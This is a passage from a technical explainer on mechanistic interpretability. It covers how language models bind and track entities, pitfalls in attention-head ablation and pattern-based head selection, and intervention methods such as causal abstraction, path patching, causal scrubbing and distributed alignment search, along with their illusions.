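They then used probes to look for a tag that marks an object as removed. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes detected the removal at both "jar" and "2". Erasing the tag at "jar", in early layers, brought the jar back into the answer. When the researchers erased it at "2", the model still left out the jar, even though "2" would be the better place for the tag because the model has not processed the box number before that point.

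The tag that affects the answer is therefore attached to the object, whichever box it was in. The original test texts couldn't reveal this, because no two boxes held the same kind of object. If the only jar is removed from Box 2, a model that suppresses jars in every box still gives the right answer.

Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which this shortcut would fail and wrote 300 texts for each. They also tried to repair the failures by erasing the tag at the object in the removal sentence.

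| Situation | Wrongly left out, CodeLlama-13B | Wrongly left out, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired, CodeLlama-13B | Repaired, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes "the hat" from Box 0 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

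The two pills are the clearest test because nothing is odd about two boxes with a pill each, whereas a reader of the hat text might reasonably suspect a mistake in the box number and assume that the hat is gone. The models differed on the peach. Llama, the larger model, almost always recovered it, so a later sentence can override the tag in that model, and its 50% repair rate is based on only a few failures. Erasing the tag helped CodeLlama less here, perhaps because the model must also work out which operation came last.

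These results come from models that did the task poorly. Without worked examples in the prompt, CodeLlama gave the exact contents of a non-empty box only 13% of the time after one operation on it. Llama scored 29%, counting empty boxes, but 91% with two worked examples in the prompt. Tang and colleagues reduced the problem by analysing mainly texts for which the model's first word was right. They also found signs of global suppression in several other models, with and without examples. But their probes and interventions used prompts without examples, so they don't show how Llama tracks boxes when it does so reliably.

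### Models trained to track states

Transformers can learn to combine successive changes across layers. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the objects' order after each rearrangement.

Some learned a method that resembles the associative scan, which combines neighbouring rearrangements first:

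$$a_0 a_1 a_2 a_3 = (a_0 a_1)(a_2 a_3)$$

One layer combines pairs of rearrangements, the next combines the results into groups of four, and so on. Each layer doubles the span, so seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements. Other models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then used a similar scan for the rest. The order of the training data alone could decide which method a model learned. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model applied the rearrangements one at a time.

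Some of these models had already trained on ordinary text, so such training doesn't prevent a transformer from learning to compose changes. Tang and colleagues suspect that the box texts make composing less necessary, because they name every object and the model can copy its answer from the context. The training also differed, in that Li and colleagues' models had to predict every intermediate state, which ordinary text rarely requires. It is not yet known whether language models use the same methods for situations described in natural language.

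### Noisy addresses, or the wrong word

The results on long lists fit the view that models bind items but use noisy addresses. When the positional signal picked the wrong group, it usually picked a nearby one, as an imprecise address would. The earlier softmax calculation, where a similar key diluted the match, is also consistent with this view. The noise needn't cause errors on ordinary text, where the signals agree. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position and one of the sharper signals select the same word, the model consistently chose it.

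On this view, the positional mechanism fails the condition that nearby bindings must not blur when they are in the middle of a list, but the model as a whole may still meet it. The requirement that one operation serve all values holds only partly, because the main signal does not depend on which name or food is involved but does depend on the group's position in the list and whether the answer comes first in the group. The condition that any value can fill any role has the strongest support, because Zhou's vectors worked in lists of entirely new names and foods.

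Removal is harder to describe as noise because the tag at "jar" has no box number, rather than an imprecise one. This violates the condition that links can change, since the model can't undo one link without affecting others. With two pills, it also violates the condition that bindings stay separate.

Nothing in the model corresponds to a location whose contents an update replaces, but this lack of a running record doesn't rule out variables. A program could log every operation and work out a box's contents only when someone asks. It would never overwrite anything, yet it would handle the two pills correctly if each entry recorded both the object and the box. A removal that ignores the box, however, does count against variables.

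"Binding with noisy addresses" is thus a fair description of how these models retrieve items from a fixed list. For boxes with changing contents, "variable" suggests a reliability that CodeLlama lacks and Llama shows only in some situations. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* uses the word in a weaker sense. Its intermediate variables are quantities that the model computes on the way to an answer, namely a group's place in the list and the identity of the item in the question. Evidence for variables in this sense doesn't show that the model can update Ann's city.

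Whether the discrete-variable reading holds may also depend on the model. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that a single token can carry information about more than one entity, but that models seem restricted in how they use the slot for the earlier entity. The models it examined struggled with a task that probably requires several bindings at one token. Newer frontier models could do the task, perhaps because they have better binding mechanisms or a way around the restriction.

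## When a head has the expected pattern but not the causal role

If a model looks up Ann's city at the final "in", some head presumably attends from there to "Rome". A quick way to look for it is to find the heads that send the most attention from "in" to "Rome", though the answer may depend on heads other than those. This takes much less compute than ablating each head in turn, because one run of the model gives the attention patterns of all its heads.

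Xu (2026) tested this shortcut on four tasks and three language models in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, a single-author preprint from June 2026. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers with about a billion parameters each. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model with 64 alternative MLPs in each layer. It uses only eight of them for any one token, so about one billion of its seven billion parameters are active at a time. The tasks were completing indirect-object sentences, completing a date range with a later year, continuing sequences such as the days of the week, and a binding task whose prompts have exactly the form of the running example.

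### Selecting heads and removing them

Xu scores a head by its selectivity, which is its attention to a target position divided by a baseline for the other positions. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, the companion paper that introduces the method, gives the baseline as $1/(T-k)$ for a text of $T$ tokens with $k$ target positions. With one target in a 256-token text, the ratio could then never exceed 255. Xu reports values above 20,000, so the baseline must in practice be the average attention that the other positions actually received:

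$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{a_{\text{target}}}{(1 - a_{\text{target}})/(T-1)}$$

Xu classifies a head as an induction head if its selectivity is at least 50. In a 256-token text, a head reaches 50 with a weight of only 0.16 on the target. A head with this label therefore attends to the target far more than to an average token, but it can still send most of its attention elsewhere.

For each task, Xu selected groups of heads by such scores, usually the top five, and replaced each head's output with its average over all prompts. The main measure was the change in accuracy, the share of prompts on which the right token scored highest. As a control, Xu removed the same number of other heads from the same layers, using ten random draws. Xu promises ten draws for every combination of task and model, but the table of these draws omits the binding task.

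Xu sorts the results into five outcomes. All the examples in the table except the interferer come from the indirect-object task. Changes are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | Largest effect of any group in that model, and at least 3 times the random control | Previous-token heads in Pythia: −82 |
| Secondary cause | Typically 10 points or more and at least 3 times the control, but another group matters more | Heads attending to the repeated name in Pythia: −33 (control −4) |
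| Correlate | The heads have the expected pattern, but removing them does little harm because the answer is already present by their layer | Heads attending to the right name in Pythia: +7 (control +3) |
| Interferer | Removing the heads improves accuracy, both together and singly | Heads selected for binding in Pythia: +37 |
| Null | Within about one standard deviation of the control | Heads attending to the repeated name in OLMoE: +1 (control −11) |

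A correlate can be hard to distinguish from a null result. The random control for Pythia's correlate had a standard deviation of 4 points, so on these numbers alone a gain of 7 points is close to null.

The indirect-object results suggest that a circuit found in one model should not be assumed to hold in another. In GPT-2 small, the name movers attend to the right name and copy it. In OLMoE, the heads with that pattern were again the primary cause, and removing them led to an 18-point drop. In OLMo, the primary cause was the heads that attend to the repeated name, and in Pythia it was the previous-token heads. OLMoE, OLMo and Pythia all scored the right name above the repeated one on over 99% of prompts, so their answers did not reveal this difference.

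Xu also stresses that no two of the twelve combinations share both a primary group and a similar effect size. This result is weaker than it sounds, because effect sizes nearly always differ, and previous-token heads were the primary group in five of the twelve. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) takes the more optimistic position in its title, though it describes its findings as initial and expresses the hope that more complex circuits will be tested.

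### Heads that look as if they bind

For the binding task, Xu wrote 500 prompts from 42 names and 30 cities, half asking about the first person and half about the second. Xu then selected the five heads in each model that looked most like lookup heads, judging by their attention from the last token to the correct city. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing different groups of heads.

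| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 49.0% | 79.0% | 91.0% |
| Five selected for binding | +37.4 | −26.6 | −9.2 |
| Five selected after excluding sink heads | −16.2 | −0.8 | +3 |
| Previous-token heads | −5.8 | −32.0 | −37.6 |
| Induction heads | −13.8 | −17.6 | about −6 |
| Random heads from the same layers | −7.6 | +6.0 | about −6 |

In Pythia, removing the five heads raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. A prompt also counts as wrong when a third word scores highest, so Xu's description of the starting point as essentially chance between the two cities is loose. A better measure is how often the right city outscored the wrong one, which was 73.2% of the time before the removal, compared with 50% for guessing. Pythia therefore already had some information about who lives where, and the gain shows that it had more than it normally used.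 The logit difference also rose, from 0.39 to about 1.43, so the gain didn't come only from suppressing words that aren't cities.

The five heads barely distinguished the two cities, giving the right one a weight of about 0.30 to 0.40 and the wrong one 0.20 to 0.34. Four of them are mainly attention sinks, which attended most strongly to the first token on a separate test text. Xu suggests that these four add a signal from the first token that competes with the lookup, and that removing them removes the competition.

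This explanation fits poorly with the ablation Xu used. Replacing a head's output with its average keeps whatever the head adds on every prompt, and a sink's contribution should be mostly the same across prompts. The ablation removes what varies between prompts, including anything the heads copy from the two cities. Perhaps these heads resemble the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, which attend to the right name and lower its logit. Xu did not examine what the heads write, so both explanations remain guesses.

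Excluding the sink heads and selecting again gave a group that Pythia does seem to rely on, since removing it lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. Three of its five members are induction heads, which is plausible for a task with a repeated "Ann lives in". However, one of the three induction heads in this "recovered" circuit, head 2 in layer 7, was also in the first group, where removing any single head had improved accuracy by 13 to 23 points. The loss from removing the new group is also only about twice that of the random control, which is below Xu's own threshold for a cause.

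The same filter made the selection worse in OLMo. The five heads selected without it are all mainly sinks, but removing them one by one showed that three helped (by 6, 10 and 17 points), one hindered by 13 and one had no effect. The filter replaced them with heads that had no effect. Xu classes 78% of OLMo's heads as sinks, so excluding sinks left few candidates, and the heads that helped were not among them. Evidently, a head can usually spend most of its attention on the first token and still be useful on this task.

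In OLMoE neither selection found much, and the previous-token heads mattered most. It isn't obvious why, since the token before "Rome" is "in", so a previous-token head at "Rome" can't pick up "Ann" in a single step. Such heads could pass the name along from "lives" to "in" to "Rome" over several layers, or they could help the model match the repeated phrase. The ablation shows that the model needs these heads, but not which of the two they do. Xu found previous-token heads to be the primary cause in three of OLMoE's four tasks and proposes that mixture-of-experts models generally build on them, but so far the evidence comes from only one such model.

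Xu concludes that researchers should ablate selected heads one at a time, and that the effect of a group is roughly the sum of the individual effects. The Pythia results contradict the second claim. If the effects summed, five heads that each add at least 13 points would together add at least 65, which is more than the 51 points available. The group added 37.

### A disputed figure for GPT-2

Xu left GPT-2 out of the comparison, saying that it can't do the indirect-object task at 124 million parameters. Xu reported 13% accuracy and found that the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 57% of prompts. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small, which has the same number of parameters, did so on 99.3% of prompts and gave the right name an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small.

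The most likely explanation is that Xu tested a different model. The companion paper lists its "GPT-2 124M" as a copy of the architecture trained on a web dataset called FineWeb, not the model OpenAI released. The binding paper doesn't specify which it used. None of Xu's twelve results depends on the figure, but the figure isn't evidence that the original GPT-2 small fails the task or that the task needs a model with a billion parameters.

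### An ablation that removes the wrong quantity

Finding the causal role of a head by ablation works only if the code removes that head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a program that did not. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, and each produces a weighted average $z_h$ with 64 entries. The software joins these end to end into a vector of 768 entries and multiplies it by one large output matrix, whose rows form a block $W_O^{(h)}$ for each head:

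$$[z_1, \dots, z_{12}]\,W_O = \sum_{h=1}^{12} z_h W_O^{(h)}$$

Removing the first head requires setting $z_1$ to zero before the multiplication. The faulty program instead set the first 64 entries of the result to zero, and each of those entries is a sum over all 12 heads.

Suppose two heads have one entry each, $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 3$, and the output matrix turns these into $2 \times (1, 1) + 3 \times (1, -1) = (5, -1)$. Without the first head, the output should be $(3, -3)$. Setting the first entry of the output to zero gives $(0, -1)$, which doesn't match the output with either head removed.

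Huang compared the two methods on a copying task in GPT-2 small. Each prompt listed four unrelated words, then repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001. The mistake is easy to make because many programs give direct access to a layer's output but not to the joined vector inside it. Huang found it in one existing program but doesn't estimate how many published results it affects. Xu's companion paper describes the correct version.

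### Room to move, and something to compare with

Even a correct ablation can appear to do nothing if the measure isn't sensitive to the change. Huang also gave GPT-2 small addition problems, and it got none right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, where an ablation can make the model much less confident without changing which word it ranks first.

Huang therefore measured the log probability of the right answer. For copying, it averaged −0.83, or a typical probability of about 0.44. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered it by 0.41 on average, which would reduce the probability to about 0.29. Similarly, in Xu's results, removing the heads that attend to the repeated name in OLMoE left accuracy unchanged, which is why the table of outcomes lists that group under "null". But the logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95, so the heads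 account for most of the model's margin.

A large effect also needs a comparison, since damaging almost any part of a model can hurt its performance. Huang chose the five heads using one half of the copying prompts and measured their effect on the other half, which guards against picking heads that mattered only by chance in the first half. Their average effect was 0.41, compared with 0.03 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.05 for 1,000 sets from the same layers.

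Xu's random controls show why a single draw isn't enough. In the first draw used as a control for OLMo's heads that attend to the repeated name, intervening on random heads raised accuracy by 5 points, and Xu called the selected heads' advantage "infinite". Over ten draws, random heads lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, and the selected heads' effect was 4.8 times as large. In OLMo's sequence task, intervening on random first-layer heads lowered accuracy by 57.5 points, compared with 80.5 for the selected heads, so most of the apparent effect would have occurred with any five heads in that layer.

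Ratios can also mislead, because they become very large when the control effect is near zero. OLMoE's name-copying heads had 34 times the effect of random heads, while Pythia's secondary group had 7.4 times the effect. But Pythia's group stood out more when measured in standard deviations of the random draws, at 3.9 against OLMoE's 3.4.

None of these controls shows that a head is specific to one task. Huang subtracted each head's effect on the addition problems from its effect on copying. For the five selected heads, the difference averaged 0.139. Removing them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27. Random sets of heads had a difference this large about 8% of the time. In a larger run that Huang had committed in advance to reporting, the difference shrank to 0.056, and random sets matched it about 27% of the time. In DistilGPT2, the difference was much larger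 and almost certainly not due to chance. The selected heads in GPT-2 small therefore matter for copying, but perhaps only because they matter for nearly everything the model does.

Four of those five heads are in the first two layers and one is in the last. None is either of the two layer 5 induction heads that Kissane and colleagues examined, even though the task is a textbook case for induction. A ranking by single ablations can miss the heads whose patterns best fit the task, possibly because other heads perform the same function.

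### When removing a head changes nothing

If ablating a head has no effect, the head may be irrelevant, or the rest of the model may be enough to produce the answer without it. Wang and colleagues describe the simplest example of the second case, in which two identical circuits run in parallel and either is enough for the right answer. Removing one has no effect, although the model uses both.

In the companion paper, Xu measured a case of attention heads sharing work. Xu trained a small model to recall a code word from earlier in a text, and four heads in its first layer attended to that word. The model answered correctly on 84% of the test texts.

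| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 |
| All four | 0.151 |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 0.847 |

Someone who tested head 3 alone would probably have dismissed it. The four separate losses add up to 0.37, but removing all four heads together caused a loss of 0.69. This can happen even if the heads aren't copies of one another. Suppose the right word leads its nearest rival by 4 points and each head supplies 1.5 of them. Without one head, the lead is 2.5 and the answer stays right, but without all four, the rival leads by 2. In that case, the logit difference would immediately show each head's share.

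Self-repair is harder to detect because other components change their behaviour after the ablation. For example, before Wang and colleagues removed the name movers in GPT-2 small, only four of the eight backup heads closely resembled them. Two others copied both names equally, and the remaining two favoured the repeated name. The intact model's patterns would therefore have been a poor guide to which heads could take over. Wang and colleagues suspected that this ability came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but they did not test the idea.

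Self-repair can hide a head's contribution even when the measure is logit difference. To keep later heads from compensating, one can fix them at their pre-ablation outputs or remove the likely substitutes at the same time. Xu did something like the second with Pythia on the indirect-object task. Removing the heads that attend to the right name had raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing those that attend to the repeated name had lowered it by 33. Removing both groups lowered it by 53 points, and the model then scored the wrong name higher on average. The heads that Xu had classed as mere correlates therefore seem to contribute once the other group is gone, although Xu reports no control that removes ten random heads.

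### What patterns are good for

Selecting heads by pattern works better for simple operations than for tasks that combine several. In a companion paper, Xu found a small group of induction heads in every model tested, and removing the group nearly eliminated the model's ability to continue repeated sequences. In a model with 124 million parameters, removing any one of three heads with an induction pattern lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, from a baseline of 16.1%. Removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered it by at most 1 point. The evidence from the larger models is weaker because low baseline accuracy left little room for a drop. OLMo got only 1% of these artificial sequences right before Xu removed any heads.

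Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) make the best case for patterns at scale in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*. They studied StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. They treated each head's attention pattern as a 256-by-256-pixel image and collected 72 million of them. They then hid half of each image and trained a masked autoencoder, a type of image model, to fill in the missing parts. An autoencoder trained on one StarCoder2 model's patterns also reconstructed those of the others with only slightly larger errors.

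The researchers then used the autoencoder's summary of each picture to sort every head's patterns into clusters. Some shapes, such as nested squares, appeared when the models read real Java code but not when they read random tokens. From the clusters alone, a classifier could predict whether the model was about to write the right token, but only modestly better than chance. It was correct 55 to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It did best on the ends of lines, and its accuracy on names and text strings was only 55 to 60%.

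Katzy and colleagues also removed the heads whose patterns had influenced the classifier most. Removing a few increased the number of correct tokens by up to 271 in 2,000 cases, the 13.6% improvement they report. They had chosen cases where the model was originally wrong half the time, so the same gain shouldn't be expected on ordinary code. When they removed more of these heads, typically a few hundred, the model suddenly got everything wrong. Removing random heads, or heads that the classifier had found uninformative, caused only a gradual decline.

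The patterns had therefore picked out heads that matter more than most, in models with up to 1,920 heads, but they didn't show whether removing those heads would help or hurt accuracy. Accuracy improved when Katzy and colleagues removed a few heads whose patterns had pointed to wrong answers, but also when they removed a few whose patterns had pointed to right ones. They suspect that circuits compete inside the model and that removing some heads resolves the competition. They recommend their method for choosing which heads to study more closely, but say that it does not explain what those heads do.

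## How to test what a head or a representation carries

Ablating a head can show that the model needs it to answer "Rome", but not whether the head supplies Ann's name, her place in the list or the city itself. To find out, researchers predict what would happen under each possibility if they changed part of the model's internal state, then make the change and check which prediction is right.

A text about three people separates these possibilities better than the running example does. The original text is:

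> Ann lives in Rome. Bob lives in Oslo. Cal lives in Lima. Ann lives in

The replacement state comes from a run on a second, counterfactual text:

> Ann lives in Cairo. Cal lives in Paris. Bob lives in Quito. Cal lives in

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Suppose the model first finds the position in the list of the person in question, then gives the city at that position. This algorithm has one intermediate variable, the position $V$. In the original text $V = 1$, and in the counterfactual $V = 2$.

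Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define when such an algorithm describes a network. The definition needs an alignment, which gives each variable of the algorithm its own set of numbers inside the network and a rule for translating those numbers into a value of the variable. The algorithm ignores any numbers left over. Let $\mathcal{L}_i$ be the state of the network under an intervention $i$, $\tau$ the translation of states, and $\omega$ the matching translation of interventions. The algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ is a causal abstraction of the network if

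$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Intervening on the network and translating the outcome must give the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm. The alignment is part of the claim. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions does not say where the network represents each variable.

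For a small network, researchers can check every case. Geiger and colleagues built one by hand that compares two pairs of shapes. It has 81 possible inputs, so there are $81^3 = 531{,}441$ ways to combine one input with replacements for both intermediate variables taken from two others, and the network and the algorithm agree on all of them. Nobody can do this for a language model, so researchers test a sample $D$ of text pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For an original text $b$, a counterfactual $s$, and a part $h$ of the network that supposedly holds $V$, it is

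$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(b;\, h \leftarrow h(s)\big) = \mathcal{H}\big(b;\, V \leftarrow V(s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ and $\mathcal{H}$ stand for the two answers, and the bracket equals 1 when they match. For the pair above, setting $V$ to 2 makes the algorithm answer "Oslo", so the pair counts as a success if the patched network also answers "Oslo".

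The score depends heavily on the choice of pairs, and the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes. Suppose that on 200 pairs like the one above, the patched model gives the city at the inserted place 150 times and the city of the inserted name 30 times. The algorithm that uses the place then has an IIA of 0.75, and the one that uses the name has 0.15. Now add 200 pairs in which both texts list the people in the same order, so that both algorithms predict the same city, and suppose the model always gives it. The scores rise to 0.875 and 0.575, although the new pairs can't distinguish the two algorithms. If $b$ and $s$ are the same text in every pair, IIA equals the model's ordinary accuracy.

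### One test with four possible answers

The simplest version of the test replaces the whole residual-stream vector at the final "in" with the one from the counterfactual run, one layer at a time.

| What the inserted vector carries | What later layers do with it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The place in the list, "second" | Fetch the second city of the original text | Oslo |
| The name "Cal" | Fetch Cal's city from the original text | Lima |
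| The answer itself | Pass it on to the output | Paris |
| Nothing relevant | Look up Ann's city as usual | Rome |

In the early layers, the answer should be "Rome", because both texts end in "lives in" and later layers can still read the name "Ann" from its position in the original. In the last layers, it should be "Paris", because the model has already retrieved the city. The layers in between are the informative ones. Prakash and colleagues' change from "coffee" to "beer" was a test of this kind.

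A vector can carry more than one of these things, as in the experiments on long lists, so it is better to record the logits of all four cities than just the top city. The pair also cannot separate order from position, because "Oslo" is both the second city and the ninth token. Separating them requires filler text at the start of the original, as in Dai and colleagues' control. Nor can the pair detect a pointer to the answer's own token, which requires a counterfactual answer that also occurs in the original.

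### Separating routing from content in one head

The same pair of texts can show what a single head does at the final "in". The head's output combines its attention pattern and its values, and a researcher can replace either with its counterpart from the counterfactual run while leaving the other unchanged. This gives four predictions for a head that finds the right city and copies it.

| | Values from the original | Values from the counterfactual |
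|---|---|---|
| Pattern from the original | Rome | Cairo |
| Pattern from the counterfactual | Oslo | Paris |

Patching only the pattern moves the head's attention to the second city's position, which holds "Oslo". Patching only the values leaves its attention on the first city's position, which now holds "Cairo".

The attention pattern of a head that copies an ordering ID might look the same as that of a head that copies a city, but the two heads respond differently to patching. Because the first city carries the tag "first" in both texts, patching the ID-copying head's values alone would leave the answer at "Rome", while patching both its values and its pattern would give "Oslo". The value patch therefore distinguishes a head that fetches the answer from one that fetches a pointer to it.

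None of this shows why the head attended to the second city in the counterfactual. A pattern contains only weights on positions, so the patched pattern leads to "Oslo" whether the head had matched the name "Cal" or the place "second". Patching just the query separates these cases. The counterfactual query is then compared with the original keys, so the head attends to "Lima" if it matches names and to "Oslo" if it matches places. Patching just the keys would not separate them for this pair, since Ann comes first in both texts.

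These predictions assume that the head has enough influence to decide the answer. Other heads usually contribute too, so the result to look for is a shift in the logits towards the predicted city.

### Blocking links and patching paths

A more direct way to test an attention link shown on a heatmap is to block it. To stop the final "in" from attending to "Rome", a researcher sets that one score to $-\infty$ before the softmax, just as the causal mask does for later tokens. This also increases the other weights. In the two-city example from the start, blocking "Rome" raises the weight on "Oslo" from 0.12 to 1, so the model might answer "Oslo" because the head now copies it at full strength, not just because "Rome" is missing. Setting the weight on "Rome" to zero after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged, but makes the head's total output smaller than usual.

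Researchers often block an attention link in many heads and layers at once, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did for the word in the question. If accuracy collapses, the model needed information carried by that link. The information may also have reached the same position through another token, in which case accuracy can hold despite the block. For example, the full stop after "Rome" can receive information about the city in one layer and pass it to the final "in" in the next.

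Path patching tests a route between two particular components. Suppose an early head seems to write each person's name at the position of their city, and a later head seems to look up cities by matching those names. The counterfactual is the original text with "Ann" and "Bob" swapped in the list, so that Ann lives in Oslo.

1. Run the model on both texts and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original again with the early head's output taken from the counterfactual and every other head held at its original output. Record the keys that the later head computes.
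3. Run it on the original a third time, replacing only the later head's keys with the recorded ones.

If the later head now attends to "Oslo" and the model gives that answer, the early head affects the answer through the later head's keys. Ordinary patching of the early head would have mixed this effect with its effects through all the other components that use its output. Geiger and colleagues treat path patching as a recursive interchange intervention, because the value inserted in the third run comes from a run that was itself patched.

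### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, researchers change something that should matter under their hypothesis and check whether the model gives the new answer they predicted. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether the model behaves as before when researchers change everything that should not matter. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as testing hypotheses through "behavior-preserving resampling interventions".

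The researcher must first state a hypothesis about which property of the input each component depends on, then replace each component's output with its output on a random other text that shares that property. For the induction heads that continue "Aunt" with "Sally", one hypothesis might be that the earlier head contributes only the identity of the preceding token. The researcher can then replace the earlier head's output at "Sally" with its output at any token that follows "Aunt" in another text, and the induction head's output with its output on any text in which it should copy "Sally".

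Researchers often score the result by comparing the scrubbed model's prediction loss with the losses of the intact model and of a model with completely shuffled inputs. If the intact model has a loss of 2, the model with shuffled inputs 6, and the scrubbed model 3, the hypothesis recovers $(6-3)/(6-2) = 75\%$ of the gap.

The missing 25% would mean that some component depends on more than the hypothesis allows. Kissane and colleagues' induction head could produce such a gap. It mostly needs two matching tokens, so scrubbing everything except the last one should largely suppress it.

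A high causal scrubbing score is weaker evidence when the hypothesis is vague. If the hypothesis is that every component depends on the entire text, the only permitted replacement for a component's output is that same output, so the score is 100%. Causal scrubbing penalises a hypothesis for leaving out something important, but not for including things the model doesn't use.

### Learning which part to patch

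So far the researcher has chosen the part to patch by hand. A vector at one position can hold a name, a place and much else, so it would be better to swap only the place. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns which directions to swap. It rotates the vector into new coordinates, exchanges the first $k$ of them and rotates back. With $h_b$ for the original vector, $h_s$ for the counterfactual one, $R$ for the rotation and $P$ for a matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates,

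$$h' = h_b + (h_s - h_b)\,R\,P\,R^{\top}$$

Gradient descent adjusts $R$ so that the model, running with $h'$, gives the answers that the algorithm predicts. The model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs not used to train $R$.

A learned mask applies a similar method to whole components. Each head or neuron gets a number $m$ between 0 and 1, and the patched run uses $m$ times its counterfactual output plus $1 - m$ times its original one. Training adjusts these numbers so that the patched run gives the predicted answers, usually with a penalty that keeps most of them at 0, and the researcher then rounds them to 0 or 1. The mask can only select whole heads or neurons, so it will miss a variable that is spread over many neurons that also carry other variables. DAS can find such a variable, but its training has far more freedom, and most of the objections to DAS concern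 the effects of that freedom.

### Directions that only seem to carry a variable

DAS keeps any direction that produces the right answers, including one that the model never uses in that way. Suppose a vector has just two entries. The first is −1 when the question is about the first person and 1 when it is about the second, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on every ordinary text, though a positive value would push the answer from "Rome" to "Oslo". Swapping either entry between two texts changes nothing. But swapping along the diagonal gives

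$$(-1,\,0) + \big((1,\,0) - (-1,\,0)\big)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = (0,\,1)$$

and the model answers "Oslo". The diagonal direction appears to hold the place in the list. In fact, the swap has used an entry that the model ignores to switch on one that it normally leaves off.

*Is this the subspace you are looking for?*, by Makelov and colleagues, described this kind of interpretability illusion. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute that followed. Makelov and colleagues considered such directions unfaithful because they exploit a part of the vector that has no effect on the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a direction the model really uses may also have a component in that part, so finding one doesn't prove an illusion. That seems right, so the geometry alone won't settle a case. In the example, the better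 evidence is that the second entry is 0 on all ordinary texts.

Even that check can fail. *Parasite Features* describes directions that combine two things a model represents but doesn't connect. Sutter and colleagues made up a rule that no English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman next to the counter are"). Using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a direction in Pythia 1B that appeared to implement this rule. Swapping it between sentences made plural verbs more likely after "the woman". The model represents gender along one direction and controls the verb's number along another, so the learned map only had to join them. Sutter and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can do this whenever the first direction separates the inputs cleanly enough, and they proved a similar result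 for rotations under stricter conditions.

Their second case is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. Llama 3.1 8B might add two-digit numbers by computing whether to carry a one. Using the learned map, Sutter and colleagues found a direction that behaved like this variable. Patching out the carry should change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, and in the best layer such patches mostly had the right effect. But when they removed the two-dimensional subspace containing the direction, the model's accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.1% on average. They could also train the map so that the same carry information changed sums by amounts other than ten, which a real carry variable should not do.

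The researchers acknowledge that the ablation isn't conclusive, because other components may have compensated. As separate evidence, they moved the prompts' representations to every point of the two-dimensional subspace and plotted how the output changed. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular prompts already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts in the region that produces plural verbs. For the two parasitic features, the direction that separated the prompts was at right angles to the direction that changed the output.

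### States that the model never meets

No ordinary text produces the vector $(0, 1)$ in the example above, and patching can create such states in other experiments too. *Parasite Features* reports that Grant and colleagues divide these departures from ordinary states into harmless and pernicious ones. A departure is harmless if it affects only parts of the vector that later layers ignore. It is pernicious if it activates a pathway that ordinary texts leave inactive, because the experiment then shows what the model can be made to do, not how it works.

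Patching a whole vector reduces the risk, because the model itself produced that vector on some text. But the combination of the vector and the text it is patched into may still be new to the model. In the three-name test, a vector about Cal is patched into a text with a question about Ann, and later heads can read both. A partial remedy is to check whether the patched vector's value along the learned direction is within the range found in many ordinary vectors. Parasite features can pass this check, because the direction that changes the output may be active on other texts.

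### A proof that any algorithm can fit

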